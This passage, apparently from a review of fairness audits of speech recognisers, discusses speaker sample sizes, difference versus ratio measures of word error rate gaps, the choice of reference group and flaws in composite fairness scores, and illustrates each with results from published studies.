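$$\log \lambda_{ij} = \log N_j + \mu_{g(i)} + r_i + t_j + d_j\, b_i$$

The random effect $t_j$ makes the sentence easier or harder for everyone, while $d_j$ makes it easier or harder for group B in particular, since $b_i$ is 1 for speakers in B and 0 for the rest. Leaving out $d_j$ makes the model simpler and the interval narrower, but Barr and colleagues found that models with only the equivalent of $t_j$ can have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates when the effect under study varies between items. They recommend including every random effect that the design justifies.

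### How many speakers an audit needs

In all these designs, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the speakers. Two groups can say the same sentences, but they can't consist of the same people. Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap the auditor wants to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and depend on the accepted risk of a false positive and the power, which is the chance of detecting a gap that exists. For a gap of 10 points, a standard deviation of 15, 95% confidence and 80% power, Herron and colleagues get about 35 speakers per group.

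The figure of 35 speakers is for a two-sided test, where $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84, although they describe the test as one-sided, which would look for a gap in only one direction. A one-sided test has a $z_\alpha$ of 1.64 and needs about 28 speakers. The higher number is the better guide because studies of gender have found gaps in both directions, and an auditor should be able to detect either.

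The number of speakers required rises quickly as the gap shrinks. Under the same assumptions, detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 141 speakers per group. Better recognisers will usually have both smaller gaps and smaller differences between speakers, and if the two shrink in proportion, the required number stays the same.

More recordings per speaker only partly make up for having fewer speakers. Suppose the WER of a single recording varies by 30 points around the speaker's own average. The audit then needs about 64 speakers in each group with five recordings per speaker, and about 38 with 50. More recordings cannot reduce that number below 35, because speakers still differ from one another.

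By this standard, several of the audits described earlier are very small. The third column below gives the gap each audit could detect with 80% power, assuming speakers vary by 15 points. The calculation treats this spread as known, so it understates the detectable gap for the smallest groups.

| Audit | Speakers compared | Detectable gap (points) | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest word lists, African American and Caucasian American | 4 and 4 | 30 | 5 |
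| Home visits by nurses, Black and white patients | 5 and 5 | 27 | 17 |
| Five commercial systems in 2019, Black and white speakers | 73 and 42 | 8 | 16 |
| Fair-Speech, Black and white speakers | 180 and 124 | 5 | 0.9 to 12.5 |
| Fair-Speech, Middle Eastern and white speakers | 17 and 124 | 11 | −0.4 to 3.5 |

The 2019 interviews have enough speakers to detect a gap of 16 points. The two smallest audits could detect only very large gaps, so they cannot show whether a gap of ordinary size exists. A large corpus can still have too few speakers from some groups. Fair-Speech, in the last row, has nearly 600 speakers but only 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers and 22 Pacific Islanders.

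*FairLENS* (Wang, Cusick and colleagues, 2024) used a larger collection, over 300 hours of speech recorded by more than 2,300 native English speakers, to audit software for the police. During collection, the team tracked the size of each subgroup and recruited more people where numbers were low, so that, for example, Asian women and white women would be about equally represented. Most of the material is scripted, such as the warning that US police read to suspects, but some prompts let people describe a car accident or a suspect in their own words.

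Wang and colleagues also use a paired test, but it pairs recognisers rather than speaker groups. For each recogniser, they measure the absolute difference between each subgroup's WER and the overall WER. They then compare two recognisers subgroup by subgroup with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size. A significant result means one recogniser's WER is more even across subgroups than the other's. The test doesn't identify which group has more errors, and a recogniser that is equally inaccurate for everyone can still score well.

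## Differences, ratios and the apparent size of a disparity

After an auditor has chosen the sentences and calculated each group's error rate, the apparent size of the disparity still depends on how the auditor compares the rates. With Whisper large-v2 on Fair-Speech, the ethnic groups furthest apart are Black speakers, with a WER of 9.52%, and Asian speakers, with 3.70%. The table expresses this result in several measures that researchers use.

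| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 5.82 points |
| WER ratio | 2.57 |
| Gap as a percentage of the higher rate | 61% |
| Gap as a percentage of the lower rate | 157% |
| Gap as a percentage of the overall WER (about 5.7%) | about 102% |
| Highest rate divided by the geometric mean of all seven groups | 2.07 |
| Average distance of the seven groups from their mean | 1.4 points |

Veliche and colleagues report a relative gap of 61%, which is the difference between the two groups' error rates divided by the higher rate. Ginjala and colleagues divide by the lower rate and report 213% for the newer Whisper large-v3, so a reader who compared the two papers might think the gap had more than tripled. Dividing by the higher rate for both models gives a rise from 61% to 68%, and dividing by the lower rate gives a rise from 157% to 213%.

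*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of face recognition, proposes the geometric mean as a steadier denominator than the lowest rate. The average distance in the last row is one of the measures Lin and colleagues catalogue. It looks small because the other six groups have similar error rates, so the one large difference has less effect on the average.

Counting correct words instead of errors leaves the absolute gap unchanged but greatly changes the ratio. If accuracy is 100% minus WER, it is 90.48% for Black speakers and 96.30% for Asian speakers. A vendor could truthfully advertise that accuracy for the worst-served group is 94% of accuracy for the best-served group, even though the worst-served group gets more than two and a half times as many errors.

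### How easier speech affects each scale

An auditor can report a difference or a ratio for any pair of error rates, whatever sentences the speakers read. But the choice of scale interacts with the choice of sentences, because easier sentences lower everyone's errors. Suppose group A has a WER of 10% on a hard script and group B has 20%, a gap of 10 points and a ratio of 2. An easier script halves A's rate to 5%.

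| Change in B's WER | B's WER on the easier script | Absolute gap | WER ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves, as A's does | 10% | 5 points | 2 |
| Falls by 8 points | 12% | 7 points | 2.4 |
| Falls by 5 points, as A's does | 15% | 10 points | 3 |

In the middle row, the easier script reduced the difference between the groups' error rates but increased their ratio, so two auditors could disagree about whether it reduced the disparity. The identical phrases in the 2020 study of five commercial systems had the same effect.

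Easier speech can also increase both the difference and the ratio between two groups' error rates. In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) tested Dutch recognisers on people who read aloud and also talked to a machine. With a recogniser trained on native adults, native teenagers had a WER of 38.6% when talking to the machine and 21.5% when reading, while non-native adults had 59.4% and 57.2%. Reading was easier for the recogniser, but it lowered the teenagers' WER far more, so the difference between the groups rose from 20.8 to 35.7 points and the ratio from 1.54 to 2.66.

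A better recogniser lowers error rates, as easier sentences do, and the apparent size of a disparity again depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. In *Everyone deserves their voice to be heard*, Raes, Lensink and Pechenizkiy (2024) tested five sizes of Whisper on Dutch sentences from Common Voice. The second-smallest model had a WER of 35.1% for men and 34.0% for women, and the largest had 7.4% for men and 6.7% for women. Raes and colleagues conclude that bias grows with model size. The relative gap did grow, with men's WER going from about 3% above women's to about 10% above, but the absolute gap shrank from 1.1 percentage points to 0.7.

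### Low ratios at high error rates

Ginjala and colleagues prefer the ratio because it doesn't depend on the overall level of error. Their Fair-Speech results also show its main weakness.

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Absolute gap (points) | Black/white ratio | Highest/lowest ratio, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.45% | 2.79% | 5.7 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
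| Whisper large-v3 | 10.25% | 9.42% | 0.8 | 1.09 | 3.13 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.09% | 7.57% | 4.5 | 1.60 | 2.28 |
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.59% | 26.25% | 15.3 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Of the nine systems, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B makes the fewest errors on Black speakers, but its Black/white error ratio is nearly twice that of Wav2Vec2, an older system without a language model. Someone choosing by ratio would pick Wav2Vec2, which makes about 33 more errors per hundred words spoken by Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues call Wav2Vec2's low ratio "low-accuracy parity". They also say Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the highest relative gap, but the smaller Qwen3 model has a higher ratio, 3.67.

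A pass-or-fail test based on a ratio has the same weakness. Raes and colleagues propose that a recogniser passes if the higher of the men's and women's WERs is at most 1.25 times the lower. They chose this tolerance after consulting the Dutch public broadcaster, whose programmes they also used as test material.

| Whisper model, all programmes | WER, men | WER, women | Absolute gap (points) | WER ratio | Result |
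|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 28.2% | 22.3% | 5.9 | 1.26 | Fail |
| Large | 71.4% | 62.6% | 8.8 | 1.14 | Pass |

The medium model makes far fewer errors than the large model for both men and women and has a smaller absolute gap, but it narrowly fails the fairness test, which the large model passes. The large model's error rates are suspiciously high, since it was the most accurate of the five on Common Voice, so they may reflect a fault in how it processed the programmes. A fairness test that a malfunctioning recogniser can pass needs a separate limit on error. Raes and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that the medium model could be considered the best when accuracy also counts.

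### Degraded audio

Ginjala and colleagues also tested how the highest-to-lowest ratio changes when recordings get worse. They added background noise, echo or silence, or blanked out parts of the speech, each at three levels of severity. They then divided the ratio on the degraded audio by the ratio on the original audio, so a result below 1 means the ratio shrank.

With 30% of the audio blanked out, the error ratio between ethnic groups shrank for all nine systems, to between 36% and 79% of its original value. Ginjala and colleagues describe this as compressing the fairness gap, but a ratio can fall sharply without any change in the absolute gap. Blanking raised the overall WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B from 4.7% to 33.9%. If it had added the same 29 points to both groups, the Black/white ratio would have dropped from 3.03 to 1.18, while Black speakers would still have had 5.7 more errors per hundred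 words than white speakers. No recogniser can transcribe words that are missing from the audio, so blanking adds errors for every group, and these far outnumber the errors that differ between groups.

Milder damage sometimes increased the ratio. On Common Voice, moderate noise raised the ratio between the worst- and best-recognised accents for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B from 1.82 to 2.96. The WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and from 8.0% to 11.5% for African accents, but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian accents. That fall enlarges the ratio, but it is probably due to chance, since noise is unlikely to make speech easier to recognise. The Canadian group has only 99 recordings and the African group 51.

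The worst-served group can also change. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted long silences into the audio, Whisper large-v3's error rate on Indian accents fell from 19.2% to 14.5%, because the silences interrupted some of the model's repetition loops. Its error rate on accents from England rose from 7.7% to 30.4%. The ratio of the highest to the lowest group error rate rose from 5.38 to 7.45, but the highest rate was for Indian accents without the silences and for accents from England with them.

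### The choice of reference group

For Whisper large-v3, the table of ethnic groups lists a WER ratio of 3.13 between Black speakers and Asian speakers, who had the lowest WER at 3.27%, and a ratio of 1.09 between Black and white speakers. Someone could cite the first ratio as proof of a severe racial disparity and the second as proof that the disparity has almost disappeared.

The reference group also affects comparisons between systems. Asian speakers were the best-recognised group for five of the nine systems, white speakers for three and Pacific Islanders for one, so the highest-to-lowest ratio does not compare the same groups each time. Ginjala and colleagues use that ratio to conclude that recognisers built on large language models don't increase racial bias. Their five systems of this kind have ratios between 2.28 and 3.68, and the three Whisper models between 3.13 and 4.04. With white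 speakers as the reference, the order is reversed, with ratios of 1.35 to 3.67 for the systems built on large language models and 1.09 to 1.77 for Whisper.

The reversal is weak evidence against their conclusion because it depends on Whisper's error rates for white speakers, which are doubtful, as discussed earlier. In the tests by Veliche and colleagues, the Black/white ratio was 3.77 for Whisper small and 2.40 for Whisper large-v2, similar to the ratios for the newer systems. Still, the reversal means that the conclusion needs a stated reference group.

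Choosing the best group after seeing the results also inflates the apparent disparity. Suppose seven groups all have a true WER of 5%, and each measured rate has a standard error of 0.5 points. The highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 1.35 points on average, a ratio of roughly 1.3, even though no disparity exists. Small groups make this worse. When Ginjala and colleagues divided Fair-Speech by first language, Whisper small had a WER of 14.3% for French speakers and about 1% for Filipino speakers, a ratio of 15. They included any language with at least 50 recordings, and the average participant supplied 45, so some groups may contain only one or two people. One more error per hundred words for the Filipino speakers would roughly halve the ratio but lower the absolute gap by only one point.

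Researchers can instead fix a reference group in advance, usually the speakers whom developers treat as standard. Patel and colleagues tried both approaches on Dutch, averaging the differences between the reference group and the others. For Whisper small on speech directed at a machine, the average difference was 18.85 points with the best-recognised group as the reference and 1.58 points with native adults. The model was the most biased of the five recognisers by the first measure and the least biased, by a wide margin, by the second. Patel and colleagues write that it had the lowest bias on all their measures, which is inconsistent with their own figures.

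The 1.58 is so low because the reference group, native adults, had a harder task than the others. Their recordings were telephone conversations, on which Whisper had a WER of 54.1%. Teenagers and older adults then had lower error rates than the reference, and their negative differences cancelled most of the positive ones for non-native speakers. A fixed reference group is therefore useful only if its recordings are comparable with everyone else's. Patel and colleagues recommend a relative measure with the best group as the reference, partly because outsiders often don't know which speakers a recogniser was trained on.

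### Scores that combine fairness and accuracy

Some benchmarks merge the disparity and the overall error rate into one score. Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025), in *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, rank recognisers on a tenth of Fair-Speech. They use a Poisson regression to estimate a WER $\hat{W}_g$ for each group $g$, and then rescale it:

$$F_g = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\hat{W}_g - \hat{W}_{\min}}{\hat{W}_{\max} - \hat{W}_{\min}}\right)$$

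The best group always gets 100 and the worst always gets 0, however close together they are. The score for a category such as ethnicity is a weighted average of these values. If the weights are each group's share of the recordings, the raw error rates of Whisper large-v2 would give a score of about 67 for ethnicity. If every group's distance from the Asian rate shrank to a tenth, so that Black speakers had a WER of 4.28% instead of 9.52%, the score would still be 67. With only two groups, the score is the better-served group's share of the recordings. Women supplied 54.5% of Fair-Speech, so any recogniser that does better on women scores 54.5 for gender, whether the gap is a tenth of a point or ten points. If all groups had exactly equal rates, the formula would divide zero by zero.

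The size of the gap affects the score only through a significance test. When the test gives a $p$ value below 0.05, Rai and colleagues multiply the category score by $p/0.05$, so a $p$ value of 0.01 cuts a score of 54.5 to 10.9. But $p$ values depend on the amount of data as well as on the gap, so running the benchmark on all of Fair-Speech instead of a tenth of it would usually lower the scores of the same recognisers.

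The final score takes the average across categories and combines it with the overall WER:

$$10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{fairness score}}{\text{WER}}\right)$$

Doubling the fairness score adds about 3 points to the combined score, as much as halving the WER. On the published leaderboard, fairness scores run only from 43 to 65, which can change the combined score by 1.8 points, while WERs run from 6% to 48%, which can change it by 9, so the ranking mostly follows accuracy. Whisper's medium model comes first, with a WER of 6% and a fairness score of 56.57. Its smallest model has a WER of 24% and a fairness score of 64.78, and Rai and colleagues conclude from this that it is fairer. The fairness score can't support that conclusion, because it does not measure how far apart the groups are.

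A paper on recognising the speech of people with a cleft lip or palate, *Normal-Anchored First-Order Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning based Whisper Fine-Tuning* (2026), keeps the size of the gap in its score. It adds the average error rate of two groups, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, to the absolute gap between them, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, and puts a minus sign in front so that higher is better. With $a$ for the lower error rate and $b$ for the higher, this is

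$$-\alpha\,\frac{a+b}{2} - \beta\,(b-a) = -\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}+\beta\right) b + \left(\beta-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right) a$$

If $\beta$ is more than half of $\alpha$, the last term is positive, so a developer can raise the score by making the recogniser worse for the better-served group. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to disclose the weights in any composite score they use, because the weights are value judgments.

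### Extra errors or proportional burden

The absolute gap is useful for measuring how much more trouble errors cause one group than another. Someone who dictates a 1,000-word letter to Whisper large-v2 has about 95 errors to correct at the average rate for Black speakers and 37 at the rate for Asian speakers. The 58 extra corrections would take about as long if the totals were 358 and 300, although the ratio would then be only 1.19.

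The ratio is more useful for comparing disparities across tasks or languages of different difficulty. For this reason, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, used relative gaps to compare men and women in 19 languages. They acknowledge that a relative gap hides the size of the absolute one. A relative gap of 10% is 0.2 points if the men's WER is 2%, and 2 points if it is 20%. A ratio also shows whether groups have improved at the same rate. If one group's errors fall by 80% and another's by 40%, the absolute gap may shrink while the second group falls further behind in relative terms.

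Ratios matter most when errors are rare but serious. In *As Biased as You Measure*, Hutiri, Patel and colleagues (2024) studied software that checks a speaker's identity by voice. They set it to accept an impostor once in 1,000 attempts on average, but for Indian men it did so once in 200. The difference is only 0.4 percentage points, and the system appeared almost perfectly fair on a measure based on differences. But an attacker who tried once a minute would be likely to get into an Indian man's account after about 3.5 hours, compared with 17 hours at the average rate. A difference could also understate the disparity between groups for a speech recogniser that rarely gets drug names wrong. However, ratios are unstable when error rates are small, so an auditor who relies on them in such cases needs a lot of data from each group.

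### Thresholds of usability

Neither the difference nor the ratio between error rates accounts for people giving up on a transcript, as they may do once it has too many mistakes. Attanasio and colleagues suggest choosing an acceptable error rate and counting how many recordings from each group exceed it. With Whisper on read speech and a limit of 20%, the share of recordings over the limit was the same for men and women in Dutch. In Arabic, it was 50% for men and 40% for women, but this difference disappeared when the limit was raised to about 40%.

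The task should justify the WER threshold above which a transcript counts as unusable. One wrong word may make a voice command fail, whereas a searchable archive of meetings can tolerate many. The threshold should also take length into account, because one mistake in a three-word command already exceeds a 20% limit. Such a limit counts WERs of 21% and 90% as the same failure. The auditor still has to choose between reporting a difference and a ratio, since the two groups' shares of unusable snippets in the 2020 study differed by about 21 percentage points, or by a factor of 14.

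### Publishing every group's rate

Readers can calculate any of the differences and ratios above from each group's WER, but they can't recover the WERs from a ratio alone. Ginjala and colleagues recommend publishing both the error rates and a relative measure. Lin and colleagues add that a system that serves everyone badly isn't fair just because the gap between groups is narrow.

Average error and the absolute gap are not enough either, although some papers on fairer training methods rely on them. *InterCorrect* (2026) judges its methods by how much they reduce the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, and finds that one method improves average accuracy while widening the gaps by age and social background. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) compares two sizes of Meta's Seamless recogniser across accents. The medium model has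 an average WER of 29% and a gap of 29 points, and the large model has 27.1% and 37.6 points. Readers can't tell from these four numbers which model makes fewer mistakes on the accent it handles worst, which is what a speaker with that accent would want to know.
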